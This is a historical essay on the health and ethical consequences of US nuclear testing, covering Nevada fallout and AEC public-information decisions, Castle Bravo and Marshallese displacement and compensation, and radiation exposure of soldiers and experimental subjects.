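Some senior officers thought the public's fear was the problem to fix. *Excerpts from documents and books*, compiled by the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, a group critical of nuclear weapons, includes two 1948 memoranda written for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In one, Lieutenant General Hull deplored the "hysterical or alarmist complex now so prevalent" and recommended "reeducation over a long period of time". In the other, Rear Admiral Parsons wanted "to lay the ghost of an all-pervading lethal radioactive cloud". In 1947, Reines had said that nobody yet knew whether such tests were safe.

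The same year the military sent Howard Hutchinson, a Navy meteorologist, to study possible sites. According to *Battlefield of the Cold War*, an official history from the Department of Energy, he concluded that tests would harm nobody if the bombs stood on high towers over prepared ground and the weather was right. He conceded that fallout from a south-western site would drift east over inhabited land. If that was unacceptable, he recommended the North Carolina coast, where the fallout would blow out to sea. In March 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb project in 1947, rejected the coast, where many people would have had to move, and decided against any site at home except in "a national emergency".

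After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 and the Korean War began in June 1950, the AEC looked at sites again. Los Alamos favoured a bombing range in Nevada because only 4,100 people lived downwind within 125 miles, compared with over 15,000 for the Trinity area and over 350,000 for a range in Utah. The Nevada count left out Las Vegas, 65 miles from the first target area, and the site did not meet Warren's standard of 150 miles without people. It was still the best of the three. But the AEC had dropped the Carolina coast and another area partly because acquiring the land would take time, and its planners wrote in December 1950 that being close to Los Alamos "could outweigh partial deficiencies in other respects".

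On 1 August 1950 a panel that included Fermi and Teller considered the fallout. *Discussion of radiological hazards associated with a continental test site*, Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary of the meeting, gives an emergency tolerance dose of 6 to 12 roentgens. The panel thought that fallout from a 25-kiloton bomb on a tower would not exceed this dose outside a half-circle 100 miles in radius to the north and east. It did not expect anyone to be hurt, but thought people might receive "perhaps a little more radiation than medical authorities say is absolutely safe". Fermi suggested that, at the upper end of the dose range, officials should warn people to stay indoors and take showers.

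By November, Los Alamos test officials were recommending the site, saying it had "no foreseeable radiation hazards" for bombs of up to perhaps 50 kilotons. The United States had not exploded a bomb since the panel met, so their added confidence did not come from new measurements. James McCormack, the AEC's director of military application, told the commissioners that the safety margins had to be real and that the public's acceptance of them "must be insured by judicious handling of the public information program". President Truman approved the site on 18 December.

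### The missing page of the press release

The AEC's draft press release contained more information than the version it published. The draft named the experts on the August panel, and the second of its two pages dealt entirely with radiological safety. Fermi and one other did not want their names used. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted every reference to radioactive danger removed, and George Marshall, the Secretary of Defense, did not want to reveal that the country had small nuclear weapons. Gordon Dean, who chaired the AEC, protested that the Joint Chiefs did not appreciate the public relations problem, but he feared that the alternative was no release at all. He accepted a rewrite that he considered "somewhat misleading", and the AEC published it without the safety page on 11 January 1951.

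The Atomic Energy Commission issued handbills headed WARNING, which stated that "no public announcement of the time of any test will be made", so people living nearby could not prepare for one.

Thomas Shipman, who ran radiation safety for the first Nevada tests, set the rules for protecting people living nearby. Because of the "somewhat delicate public-relations aspect of the affair", he wanted no drastic action that might disturb people unless it was essential to protect them from "almost certain damage". He assumed that the public could receive up to 25 roentgens in an emergency without danger. Between 25 and 50, officials would ask people to stay indoors, wash and change their clothes, and above 50 they would consider evacuation. He limited workers at the site to 0.3 roentgen a week, so the level at which officials would ask residents to stay indoors equalled about 83 weeks of exposure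 at the workers' limit.

Shipman's threshold was reasonable if the only concern was radiation sickness, but it did not account for later cancers or radioactive material people swallowed. Officials at Trinity had also monitored external radiation without considering what people might inhale or eat.

The first five tests, in January and February 1951, used bombs dropped from aircraft and exploded high above the ground, which kept local fallout low. But radioactive snow fell in the Midwest and Northeast, and the AEC learned of it from outside reports because it had no distant monitoring network. When the series ended, Carroll Tyler, the AEC official in charge, announced that there had not been "a single incident of damage to humans". This claim was justified for burns and broken glass, but nobody could yet know whether the tests would cause cancer.

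### Shot Harry and the dead sheep

Later tests used towers, which put the fireball closer to the soil. On 19 May 1953 the AEC exploded Harry, a 32-kiloton bomb, on a tower, and the wind carried the cloud over St George, a small town in Utah well over 100 miles to the east. The town was outside the half-circle that the 1950 panel had drawn, but the panel had been thinking of a smaller bomb. When radiation readings in the town rose, officials told residents to stay indoors for a few hours, and monitors washed contaminated cars. The AEC gave this warning only when the fallout was already arriving, and it gave no advice about milk.

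People in the area showed no outward injury, and AEC reassurances at first calmed local concern. But inside the agency, Lieutenant Colonel Raymond Campbell, whom it had asked to assess the site's future, wrote that fallout on a nearby town could cause beta burns, skin injuries from the electrons that fallout emits. Hair would fall out and ulcers might form. His stated worry was that this "would probably arouse immediate public clamor for the closing of the Proving Ground".

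In early June Utah officials told the AEC that several thousand of about 10,000 sheep had died after wintering near the test site. On 10 June Gordon Dunning, of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, told the commissioners that some of the surviving sheep had beta burns in their nostrils and on their backs. The commissioners discussed the "serious public relations problems" and the importance of giving the public "the full facts" immediately. A week later the division's director reported that the investigators thought radiation had not killed the sheep, though it could have contributed to their deaths. But Robert Thompsett, a Los Alamos veterinarian who had examined the flocks for the AEC, stated that the agency "has contributed to great losses".

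The AEC put off publication and ordered experiments. Its laboratory at Hanford, in Washington State, compared thyroid tissue from the Utah sheep with tissue from animals it had treated experimentally, and saw no sign of radiation damage. Los Alamos and the University of Tennessee irradiated the skin of other sheep to see whether the lesions matched, but the results were less conclusive. At a meeting on 29 October, several participants doubted that the data explained much. Dunning, who had described the beta burns to the commissioners in June, then pushed through a statement that "a preponderance of evidence" showed that fallout had not caused the lesions, and nearly everyone present signed it.

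In January 1954 the AEC announced that radiation could not account for the sheep's lesions or deaths, and did not mention the dissenters. The Public Health Service and the Department of Agriculture agreed with the AEC, but the State of Utah did not. The ranchers sued and lost, though decades later the judge concluded that the government had deceived his court.

The AEC's conclusion may have been partly right, since it was the driest year in two decades and the sheep were undernourished. The agency did pay for twenty horses on which its staff had found "unmistakable signs of beta burns". But its own investigators had not ruled out radiation as a "contributing factor", and the AEC never told the ranchers, who had to decide where to winter their animals.

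### Booklets for residents and forecasts for Kodak

After the Harry test, the AEC refused to authorise new activity at the site while a committee under Tyler reviewed it. The committee recommended continuing, with restrictions on yield and weather and a public exposure limit of 3.9 roentgens in a year instead of 3.9 roentgens in thirteen weeks. It also recommended "a more extensive educational and informational program".

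In booklets from 1955 and 1957, the AEC told the site's neighbours that they were active participants in the national test programme and thanked them for accepting inconvenience and risk without fuss. But residents had no chance to refuse the risk, and the AEC had not told them enough to judge it. In the 1957 booklet, the AEC predicted reports of Geiger counters "going crazy" and advised readers, "Don't let them bother you." Three years earlier, it had cut its own exposure limit to a quarter of the previous level, after fallout that it had publicly played down.

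Photographic companies received more useful information than people near the test sites did. Trinity's fallout had contaminated packing material used by Eastman Kodak and fogged its X-ray film. When radioactive snow fell around Kodak's factories in Rochester, New York, after the first Nevada tests, the industry complained, and the AEC agreed to give manufacturers advance notice of tests and of where fallout was likely to go. This proves that the AEC could forecast fallout and pass the forecast on to civilians, though it does not prove that the AEC thought the snow was dangerous to drink, since film is far more sensitive to radiation than people are.

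A dairy farmer in Utah could have used the same forecast to feed his cows stored hay for a few weeks while the iodine-131 decayed. The AEC's scientists had reason to think of this, because by 1953 they were examining sheep thyroids for radiation damage and so evidently knew that grazing animals could take in radioactive iodine. It is less clear when anyone in the agency first worked out the danger to a child drinking a litre of milk a day.

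### Testing the officials' reasons

Competition with the Soviet Union was a reason for testing, and perhaps for testing in a hurry, but a poor reason for silence about fallout. Marshall wanted to hide the existence of small bombs, but newspapers guessed that they existed from the first explosions, which people could see from Los Angeles. Advice about washing or milk would have revealed nothing about how the bombs worked.

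Officials also feared panic. After one test broke windows in Las Vegas, they publicly warned people to stay away from windows during later tests. Residents set their alarm clocks to watch, and Dean thought the tests had brought the city one of its biggest influxes of tourists. People might have reacted differently to a warning about radiation, which they can't see, but the AEC had no evidence that they would panic. Campbell's memorandum suggests that officials feared, more specifically, that well-informed people would demand an end to the tests, which they were entitled to do even if they might have been wrong.

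The best defence of the officials is that many of them clearly believed the doses were small. Shipman compared 25 roentgens to a moderately thorough X-ray examination, and the average dose around the site did turn out to be low. But officials were most confident about external radiation, which they had measured, and they had hardly looked at radiation in food. Believing that a risk is small also does not justify hiding it. The 1950 panel had described the risk in one plain sentence, which the AEC could have printed in its press release.

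The AEC had a conflict of interest because it both ran the tests and vouched for their safety. Tyler, who chaired the review of the Nevada site, also managed its tests. His committee included the director of Los Alamos, which needed the tests, and the AEC's own head of public information. When the sheep were studied, the AEC chose the scientists, wrote the conclusions and decided which opinions to publish. These people could understate the danger without being dishonest, because they might lose the site if they overstated it, while the harm from understating it would fall on others and might not appear for decades.

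An independent body with access to the secret files could have approved the same tests and still published Thompsett's dissent. Utah came closest to being such a body, but it had neither the data nor any power to stop the tests.

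## The Marshall Islands: exposure, displacement and an unfinished settlement

The UN had a formal say, at least on paper, in the American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, whereas nobody outside the federal government, including the state of Utah, had one in the Nevada tests. The islands are low coral atolls between Hawaii and the Philippines, which the United States took from Japan in 1944. On 2 April 1947 the UN Security Council made them part of a trust territory and charged the United States, which governed it, with protecting the islanders' rights and health. The Council also classed the territory as a strategic area, which left the final say with the Council itself, where the United States had a veto. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices there. OHCHR's *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), a report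 from the UN human rights office, puts their combined yield at about 108 megatons, equivalent to about 7,200 Hiroshima bombs.

The first two tests came before the trusteeship. In early 1946 American officials asked the 167 people of Bikini to leave their atoll temporarily for "the good of mankind and to end all world wars", and in March they went. They could hardly have refused the power that had just occupied their islands, and they agreed only to a temporary absence. In May, after they had left, Oppenheimer wrote to President Truman that laboratory methods could yield more useful information than the tests, but the tests went ahead in July.

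The Bikinians were first moved to Rongerik Atoll, which had too little food, and reports that people were starving reached the UN. In 1948 the Americans moved them to Kwajalein and then to Kili, a single island less than half the size of Bikini, with no lagoon to fish in. The people of Enewetak had to leave in December 1947. Officials said they would be away for three to five years, but they did not return until 1980.

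### Castle Bravo, hour by hour

Bravo, the first shot of the 1954 test series Operation Castle, yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 5. Forecasters expected the upper part of the cloud to move east-north-east, just clear of the inhabited atolls. The last forecasts before the shot were less favourable, but the commanders went ahead, and the wind carried much of the debris east over Rongelap, about 100 nautical miles away, and on towards Utrik.

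Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, reconstructed the day from the records of the military task force that ran the test. One worked at Los Alamos and the other at a Pentagon agency, so they had no motive to make the task force look worse than it was. The main events of 1 March, with the fishing boat's time from the Nuclear Museum, were these:

- **06:45.** Bravo explodes.
- **About 08:15.** Fallout reaches a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, 80 miles east of Bikini.
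- **About 10:00.** People on Rongelap notice a fine powder. At 11:30 the schoolteacher, Billiet Edmond, dismisses his pupils and they walk out into it. It turns the leaves of the coconut trees white.
- **13:18.** An automatic radiation monitor on Rongerik, where an American weather detachment is working, begins to register fallout.
- **14:50.** The monitor's pen is stuck at the top of its scale, 100 milliroentgens an hour.
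- **About 16:00.** A garbled radio message reading "over 100" reaches Breslin, the official responsible for the monitors, on the command ship.
- **19:45.** A tracking aircraft reports contamination near Rongerik.
- **About 21:00.** A second message from Rongerik explains that the pen has been off the chart since early afternoon.
- **00:10 on 2 March.** The men on Rongerik receive an order to stop work and stay inside metal buildings.

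Breslin guessed correctly what "over 100" meant. But a broken detector can also give an off-scale reading, and these monitors had often broken down. Minutes earlier, an aircraft that should have been near Rongerik had reported clean air, but it was far from the atoll. The crew had stayed too long in a holding pattern and then changed their route. The commanders worked out aircraft positions from flying time and did not learn of either for several days. Nobody had trained the weathermen to interpret the monitor, and one sergeant called it "one screwy recorder". In a report the following January, the team that ran the monitoring network still called the use of untrained operators "a particularly gratifying achievement".

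The commanders also judged that the reading, even if genuine, was tolerable. Fallout decays quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly as time to the power of −1.2. If the dose rate is R at a time t after the explosion, someone who stays in the open indefinitely from then on will therefore receive a total of about 5 × R × t. For 0.1 roentgens an hour at seven hours, the total is 3.5 roentgens, just under the task force's limit of 3.9. The arithmetic was sound, but the instrument could not record more than 0.1 roentgens an hour, so the commanders had treated a minimum as an estimate. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that by 21:00 the commanders had enough information to see that Rongerik, and by inference Rongelap, would have to be evacuated.

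Two to three days passed before the task force evacuated Rongelap and Utrik. By then the people on Rongelap had received about 2 grays, enough to cause radiation sickness, and those on Utrik roughly 0.1 gray. In Te Ao Māori News' *Marshall Islands nuclear legacy threatens Pacific communities decades later* (2026), Danity Laukon, who runs a Marshallese youth organisation, recounted her community's memory that children played in the powder, and then their skin burned and their hair fell out.

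The task force never evacuated Ailuk, another atoll under the cloud. Officials knew that people who stayed there would exceed the permitted dose, but judged that "the effort required" was "too great" for the health risk. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that Bravo overexposed about 665 island residents, more than twice the roughly 250 on Rongelap and Utrik.

All 23 of the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew were exposed to radiation, and one died several months later. Japanese doctors blamed the radiation, while American officials pointed to hepatitis from his blood transfusions. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million without admitting legal liability. The people of Rongelap, who had received a dangerous dose on the same day, waited until 1964 for $950,000. Japan could press a claim as a sovereign state, but the islanders' only government was the United States.

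In May 1954 Marshallese leaders asked the UN Trusteeship Council to have the tests stopped or, if they were "absolutely necessary", to have every precaution taken. The United States exploded another bomb the following week. In July its representative told the council that no other place under American jurisdiction would have been less dangerous, and that everyone exposed was "now restored to health", though nobody could know that only four months after the exposure. The council accepted further tests on condition that precautions were taken, and did so again when the islanders petitioned in 1956. The United States went on to explode 49 more devices. The council had the authority that Utah lacked, but its only information about the islanders' health came from the government doing the testing.

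### Project 4.1: patients or research subjects

The doctors who treated the evacuees also studied them in a secret programme called Project 4.1. From 1954, medical teams from the AEC's Brookhaven National Laboratory regularly visited the people of Rongelap and Utrik to examine and treat them. Many Marshallese came to believe that they had been guinea pigs. That belief can mean that the United States exposed them on purpose, or that it used them for research after an accident, and the evidence for these two claims is very different.

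On whether the islanders were exposed deliberately, the Department of Energy cites the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in 1994. The committee "found no evidence" that the exposures were "motivated by research purposes", either in 1954 or after the islanders went home. The confusion on the command ship also looks much more like a mistake than a plan. Victor Bond, one of the Brookhaven doctors, told Newsday in *Questions and answers about the island and the lab* that the situation had come about "by means other than our desire to do research".

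This leaves open whether the islanders agreed to be studied afterwards. Brookhaven plainly regarded the work as research, since *Medical Studies of Marshall Islanders and Study of Radiation Effects*, which the laboratory wrote while the AEC still existed, includes a formal assurance that a committee reviewed its work on human subjects. Konrad Kotrady, a doctor who represented the laboratory in the islands for a year in the mid-1970s, reported in 1977 that many islanders distrusted it. They objected that its doctors had not told patients about the plutonium found in their urine, and people can hardly consent to a study that withholds their own results.

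The islanders received care from the programme, and its findings had medical value. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Fallout* calls the exposure a "tragic mishap" and adds that the unexpectedly important role of radioactive iodine in thyroid damage was useful to know after the Chernobyl accident. Doctors normally learn from the patients they treat, but these patients had no other doctors to go to, and the agency paying for their care was also responsible for their injuries.

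### Going home, and leaving again

In 1957 the AEC declared Rongelap "perfectly safe for human habitation", and the islanders went back. Officials had also noted that their return would "afford most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". This doesn't contradict the Advisory Committee, since officials could note a benefit without acting for the sake of it. The safety assessment was weak in any case. The AEC's staff had calculated that gamma rays from the ground would give less than half a roentgen a year, the limit for the general population, but they had not properly allowed for radioactivity in local food, an omission they had also made in Nevada.

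The Rongelapese lived on the atoll for 28 years. In 1985, worried about the remaining radioactivity, they asked to be evacuated and resettled on Kwajalein and Majuro.

Bikini followed a similar course. The United States declared it habitable in 1968, and 139 people returned, though others did not believe the assurance. Later measurements showed rising levels of caesium-137 in the returnees' bodies, and in 1978 the Americans moved them out again.

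Enewetak's people returned in 1980 after a $218 million clean-up, but they could safely use only about 650 of the atoll's 1,950 acres. As part of the clean-up, the army built the Runit Dome by putting about 76,000 cubic metres of contaminated soil and debris into a crater left by a 1958 test and covering it with concrete in 1979. It did not line the bottom of the crater, so groundwater that rises and falls with the tide touches the waste. American planners had also considered dumping the soil and debris at sea or shipping it to the United States.

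The Department of Energy says leaks would make little difference because the radioactivity in the dome is "dwarfed" by what already lies in the lagoon. This is probably true, but it is little comfort to people who fish there. The department also puts current dose rates from the remaining contamination below the general international limit of 100 millirem (1 millisievert) a year. A UN rapporteur, Bernard Duhaime, calls the dome a nuclear time bomb in Tahiti Infos' *Essais nucléaires américains* (2026), which adds that the concrete has cracked and the sea is rising. The department's figures do not support the idea of an imminent disaster, but plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and the island is barely above sea level.

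### The $150 million settlement

In the early 1980s about 5,000 islanders sued the United States in the Court of Claims. They argued that the government had taken their land without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires, and that it had broken an implied promise to look after them. The judges allowed several of these claims to proceed, including the Bikinians' two main claims. Meanwhile the Marshall Islands were negotiating independence in a treaty, the Compact of Free Association, which took effect in 1986. In section 177 the United States accepted responsibility for compensating Marshallese citizens for the tests. A linked agreement created a fund of $150 million in "full and final settlement" of all claims and took them out of the American courts.

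Lum and colleagues (2005) describe the plan for the fund in *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*, an analysis for the US Congress. The $150 million would stay invested and earn $18 million a year for 15 years, a return of 12 percent. Of the resulting $270 million, the four worst-affected atolls would get $183.75 million, and health care and monitoring would get $33 million. The Nuclear Claims Tribunal, a new body that would judge individual claims, would get $45.75 million for awards and $7.5 million for running costs.

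The fund lost 15 percent of its value in 1987 but had earned about $160 million by 2001, or roughly 7 percent a year on the original sum. Payments exceeded these earnings, so its managers drew on the capital, and by 2005 only about $4 million remained.

The Tribunal paid anyone who had lived in the islands during the tests and later had one of 35 listed conditions, without requiring proof that radiation was the cause. By the end of 2004 it had awarded over $85 million for illness and injury and paid $71 million. Because it paid in instalments as money allowed, more than 40 percent of the recipients had died before getting the full amount. It awarded $386 million to Enewetak and $563 million to Bikini for lost land, clean-up and hardship. The two communities together received $3.9 million, less than half a cent per dollar awarded. Later awards brought the Tribunal's total to more than $2.3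 billion, and OHCHR found that no claimant had received full compensation.

Some of the property awards were probably too high. Lum and colleagues accept the Tribunal's method but think the Tribunal relied on inflated rents, which the Marshallese government had influenced. A second appraisal of Bikini, prepared for the official who defended the fund, used lower figures. Reducing the Tribunal's estimate of Bikini's lost use in the same proportions gives about $125 million before interest, instead of $232 million. That is still most of the $150 million fund, for one atoll and without the cost of cleaning up its soil.

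### Changed circumstances

The agreement allowed the Marshall Islands to ask Congress for more money only if injuries emerged that nobody could reasonably have identified in 1986 and that made the settlement "manifestly inadequate". Congress did not have to agree. In September 2000 the Marshallese government asked for about $3.3 billion, mostly for a 50-year health programme and the unpaid property awards.

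The Marshallese argued that they had settled without knowing the facts. American officials had attributed most of the damage to Bravo, and the United States did not declassify the yields of the other 66 tests until the early 1990s. When the parties made the agreement, the accepted limit for public exposure was 500 millirem a year. By 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency was recommending 15 for cleaned-up sites in the United States, and the Marshallese wanted the same protection. By that standard, at least nine more atolls had suffered dangerous fallout. The Marshallese also argued that the 1986 sum was a political compromise, reached before anyone had measured the damage, and that investment returns and medical costs had turned out far worse than both sides assumed. They said that much of the money the United States had already spent had gone to American research.

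In November 2004 the Departments of State, Energy and Defense rejected the petition. They argued that the two governments had made a final settlement, that Marshallese voters had approved the Compact in a plebiscite, and that disappointing investments and high medical bills were not newly discovered injuries. They cited a 1994 survey, endorsed by independent scientists, that found unsafe contamination on only four atolls, and monitoring that showed people living on cleaned-up islands received less than 15 millirem a year. They also said the Tribunal had been too generous, paying for illnesses that American schemes did not cover and compensating people who were unlikely to have been exposed. By the US government's count, it had already spent $531 million on compensation and assistance.

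The American reading of the clause is the more natural one for the fund's poor returns, because the clause covers undiscovered injuries and a fall in share prices isn't one. The departments had a weaker case on the clean-up. The 15-millirem figure was only guidance, as Lum and colleagues point out, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a binding limit of 25 for closed nuclear plants. The departments insisted on 100 while conceding that American clean-ups generally aim well below it, and did not explain why the islands should be different. Low doses among the present inhabitants also prove little about atolls that people have left because of the contamination.

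It is harder to say whether the islanders could have known more in 1986, and one episode supports both answers. As a boy on Likiep Atoll, Tony de Brum watched an American destroyer arrive in the week after Bravo to take soil and water samples. In 1979, by then a senator, he asked the US Interior Department for the results. The department replied that the available data included none. Kunkle and Ristvet later found them in the task force's own radiation report. They also found that a 1955 report giving fallout doses for 27 atolls, which the Marshallese government first received in 1995, had been open to researchers since 1959. They blame poor scholarship, not secrecy. On their account, much of the evidence was technically public before the settlement, which weakens the claim that it was new. But it is unreasonable to expect the islanders to have found measurements that American officials could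 not find in their own records when a Marshallese senator asked for them.

Congress has never acted on the petition, and no American court has decided whether the compensation was adequate. In 1987 the Court of Claims dismissed the islanders' suits because Congress had removed its power to hear them. It added that it was too early to judge the settlement's adequacy, which depended on what the Tribunal eventually paid. The Bikinians sued again once it was clear that the Tribunal could not pay. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that the settlement barred the case, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

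One legal question from 1987 also remains open, namely whether the Marshallese government could settle the islanders' claims against the United States. A government can normally settle claims against another country only for people who were its citizens when the harm occurred, and in 1954 there was no Marshallese state. Lum and colleagues doubt that this argument would succeed, because both governments clearly meant the agreement to cover these people. Still, the bargain was odd, because the United States was settling the islanders' claims with a government that was negotiating its independence from the United States.

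### Renewal without reparation

The Compact's economic terms came up for renewal in 2023, which gave the Marshall Islands some leverage, because the Compact lets the United States keep other countries' armed forces out of a large area of the Pacific. Palau and Micronesia, which have similar compacts, signed in May. The Marshallese held out until October over the nuclear legacy. They had claimed about $3 billion in damages and received $2.3 billion over 20 years as development aid.

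The new terms took effect on 1 May 2024 and left the 1986 settlement unchanged. Some of the money may reach people affected by the tests, because the Marshallese government says it will use a renewed trust fund for them. But the United States has not accepted that it owes them anything more, which matters to people who have also been asking for an apology. BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands* listed an apology among the UN's proposals in 2024.

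Tawanakoro's *Nuclear justice, climate resilience top Marshall Islands president’s parliamentary agenda* (2026) reported in August that President Hilda Heine was still prioritising the issue. On 1 October the UN human rights office presented a new report in Geneva. The report called for reparations, the release of classified records and an acknowledgement from the UN body that had let the tests continue, according to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026). David Anitok, a Marshallese senator, told the meeting that his people had been deceived and exploited under a UN trusteeship that failed them. The American seat was empty because the United States had left the Human Rights Council the year before. HotNews.ro's *Insulele pe care SUA și-au testat armele nucleare* reported the established American position that the United States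 has settled all claims and provided over $600 million.

The United States and the Marshall Islands disagree about whether any records remain secret. The Department of Energy has long said that all known classified documents about the islands are now public and online. The 2024 terms include $10 million to make records easier to use, but Fakti.bg's *ООН призова САЩ за повече помощ за Маршаловите острови заради ядреното наследство* (2026) notes that this covers only documents the United States has already released.

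## Soldiers and patients exposed by order or experiment

The American weathermen on Rongerik who were exposed to Bravo's fallout were there on military orders. More than 200,000 American service members took part in nuclear tests between 1945 and 1962, most of them also under orders. In those years, doctors working for the government's nuclear agencies also gave radioactive substances to hospital patients who had come to them for treatment.

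### Contaminated ships at Operation Crossroads

About 42,000 people took part in Operation Crossroads, the two tests of July 1946 for which the Bikinians had left their atoll. The Navy anchored a fleet of old warships in the lagoon to see what atomic bombs would do to them. The second bomb exploded underwater and drenched the fleet in radioactive spray. Sailors boarded the ships and tried to scrub them clean until Stafford Warren, the doctor who had called Trinity a narrow escape, persuaded the commanders to stop.

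*The Bomb Tests*, a chapter of the 1995 final report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), reports that Warren feared "difficult and expensive medico legal problems" if the Navy put crews back on the ships. In 1947 the head of the Veterans Administration (VA) met military doctors and General Groves, who was reportedly "very much afraid" of claims from men who had been at Bikini. Their advisers proposed an Atomic Medicine Division in the VA whose existence would stay confidential, while the VA publicised a radioisotope programme.

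The VA's inspector general later concluded that the claims had not come and that the division never started work. But officials had foreseen that men might fall ill years later. According to a Defense Department letter of 1952, the Army had been keeping detailed records of soldiers' doses to protect the government if many veterans sued after an atomic war.

### Closer each year at Desert Rock

From November 1951 the Army brought troops to the Nevada site for exercises it called Desert Rock. For the first one it kept them seven miles from the explosion, the distance the AEC required for its own staff. Early in 1952 the Defense Department asked to station troops 7,000 yards away, about four miles. Shields Warren (not the Warren of Crossroads), who headed the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, objected on safety grounds, but Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, let the military go ahead.

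A military study that December stated that "there is no known tolerance for nuclear radiation", but recommended a higher limit for soldiers than for AEC workers because soldiers would be exposed very rarely. The AEC then handed over responsibility for the troops' safety, but warned that an operation exceeding the AEC's limits might become hazardous. For the 1953 exercises, the military allowed soldiers 6 roentgens per test series, while the AEC's standard for its own workers was 3 in thirteen weeks. Troops came within 3,500 yards of ground zero that year, according to The National Interest's *No Longer Classified*. An official account, *Military On-Site Training and Observation*, gives some distances of less than 2,500 yards.

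The planners were concerned with radiation sickness, and these limits were well below the dose that causes it. At a Defense Department meeting in 1950, one military participant said that since many men on such missions would not come back anyway, a cancer 20 years later was "of no significance to us". Nearly everyone came home from Nevada, though his reasoning might apply to bomber crews in a nuclear war. Some officers took the long-term dangers seriously. In 1952 the Navy's Bureau of Medicine refused to let trainers spray radioactive material on ships, because sailors might take it into their bodies.

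Before each explosion the troops heard lectures on the effects of nuclear weapons, and afterwards they toured a display of damaged equipment. The lectures were also meant to make the men less afraid, so a soldier could hardly judge his risk from them. The Los Angeles Times' *Brass Wanted to ‘Erase’ Soldiers’ Fear of Radiation* quotes a Pentagon briefing paper of February 1953 on removing "the folklore and superstition regarding atomic explosions" from the men's minds.

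Psychologists from the Human Resources Research Office (HumRRO), an Army contractor, studied whether this worked. After the 1952 exercise, they found that the men's feelings about atomic dangers had barely changed and that the troops reacted more strongly to questions about ordinary combat. They doubted that the exercises were worth the cost, but the Pentagon continued them. In 1957, Army troops staged an airlift assault at the test of Smoky, the most powerful bomb ever exploded on a tower in Nevada. The Army tested soldiers' psychological reactions again that year at another test, Galileo, according to the Defense Nuclear Agency.

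### One film badge per platoon

A film badge is a piece of photographic film that darkens in proportion to the radiation it receives. For the 1953 Nevada tests, badge records exist for only 2,282 of 17,062 participants, about 13 percent. The Army had decided to issue one badge to each platoon of troops on manoeuvres and one to each bus of observers, so the dose recorded for most men comes from a badge worn by someone else.

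The badges also missed some of the radiation. In 1953 a few officers volunteered to go closer to the explosions than the troops, under a limit of 10 roentgens. Their badges recorded an average of 14 roentgens, and a declassified memorandum puts the true dose at about 24 rem once neutrons are included. The badges also could not measure inhaled dust. According to the surviving records, the average dose for all participants was below 1 rem, and about 1,200 men received more than 5 rem. Those figures are probably right about the general scale, but they are not reliable enough to determine any one man's dose.

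### Whether an order can replace consent

An army cannot operate by consent. Officers send soldiers on live-fire exercises that occasionally kill one of them, and most people accept this because the training prepares soldiers for something worse. That defence holds only if the training is useful and officers limit the danger to what the training requires. HumRRO thought the training at the nuclear tests had changed very little, and the troops stood closer than the AEC allowed its own staff to stand.

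Even when an order excuses sending soldiers into danger without their consent, it does not excuse failing to inform them or to care for them afterwards. An officer who gives such an order owes each soldier a record of his dose and later medical checks, at least as much as he would owe them to a volunteer.

Whether the soldiers were research subjects matters because, from 1953, Pentagon rules gave research subjects a right to refuse. ACHRE identified six activities at the tests that would count today as research on people, including the psychological studies and flights through the mushroom cloud. These involved at most 3,000 of the 200,000 or more people who took part in the tests. At the time, the military treated only two of the six as human research, the one involving officer volunteers and the experiments on how long the flash blinded people. The Department of Energy reports that ACHRE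 did not class the atomic veterans' exposures as human experiments, because the government had exposed them for other purposes.

The distinction is fair to the planners, but it gave the veterans little comfort. Many told ACHRE that the government had put them at risk without planning the data collection and follow-up studies that an experiment would have required to measure the harm.

The military had also sworn many of the men at the tests to secrecy, so a man who kept his oath could not tell his own doctor where he had been. Congress released them from the oath only in 1996. In 1980 federal epidemiologists reported an unusual number of leukaemias among the men at the Smoky test, and Congress later passed two benefit laws. The 1984 law let veterans of atmospheric tests claim for disabilities related to radiation. The 1988 law introduced presumptive compensation, which pays anyone who meets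 fixed criteria of place, time and disease, without proof that radiation caused the illness. Since the courts did not let soldiers sue over injuries suffered in service, these benefits were effectively their only remedy. Veterans and widows complained to ACHRE that claims could depend on records that were missing or wrong. The Defense Nuclear Agency's *History of the NTPR Program* describes the effort, begun in 1978, to work out who had been at which test and what dose they had received. In 2022 the Pentagon created a commemorative service medal for atomic veterans, most of whom had died by then.

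### Experiments on patients, pupils and prisoners

ACHRE identified nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people that the federal government paid for between 1944 and 1974. Most used tiny amounts of radioactive tracers, which doctors follow to see how the body handles a substance. The table below lists five of the best-known experiments and one secret release into the air.

| People exposed | Number and dates | Radiation | Purpose |
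|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients injected with plutonium | 18, 1945–47 | About 5 micrograms for most, 95 for two | Estimating the plutonium in a worker's body from his urine and faeces |
| Pregnant women at Vanderbilt University, Tennessee | About 800, late 1940s | Radioactive iron in a drink; up to about 15 rad to the fetus, on one early estimate | How the body absorbs iron in pregnancy |
| Boys at the Fernald school, Massachusetts | About 70, 1946 and 1950–53 | Radioactive iron or calcium in breakfast food; at most about 330 millirem | How cereal affects the absorption of minerals |
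| People living around Hanford, Washington State | No count, December 1949 | About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 released into the air | Testing ways to detect Soviet plutonium plants |
| Cancer patients in Cincinnati | About 90, 1960–71 | 25 to 300 rad to all or part of the body | Cancer treatment, and data on how radiation would affect soldiers |
| Prisoners in Oregon and Washington State | 131, 1963–73 | About 8 to 600 rad to the testicles | Effects on sperm production |

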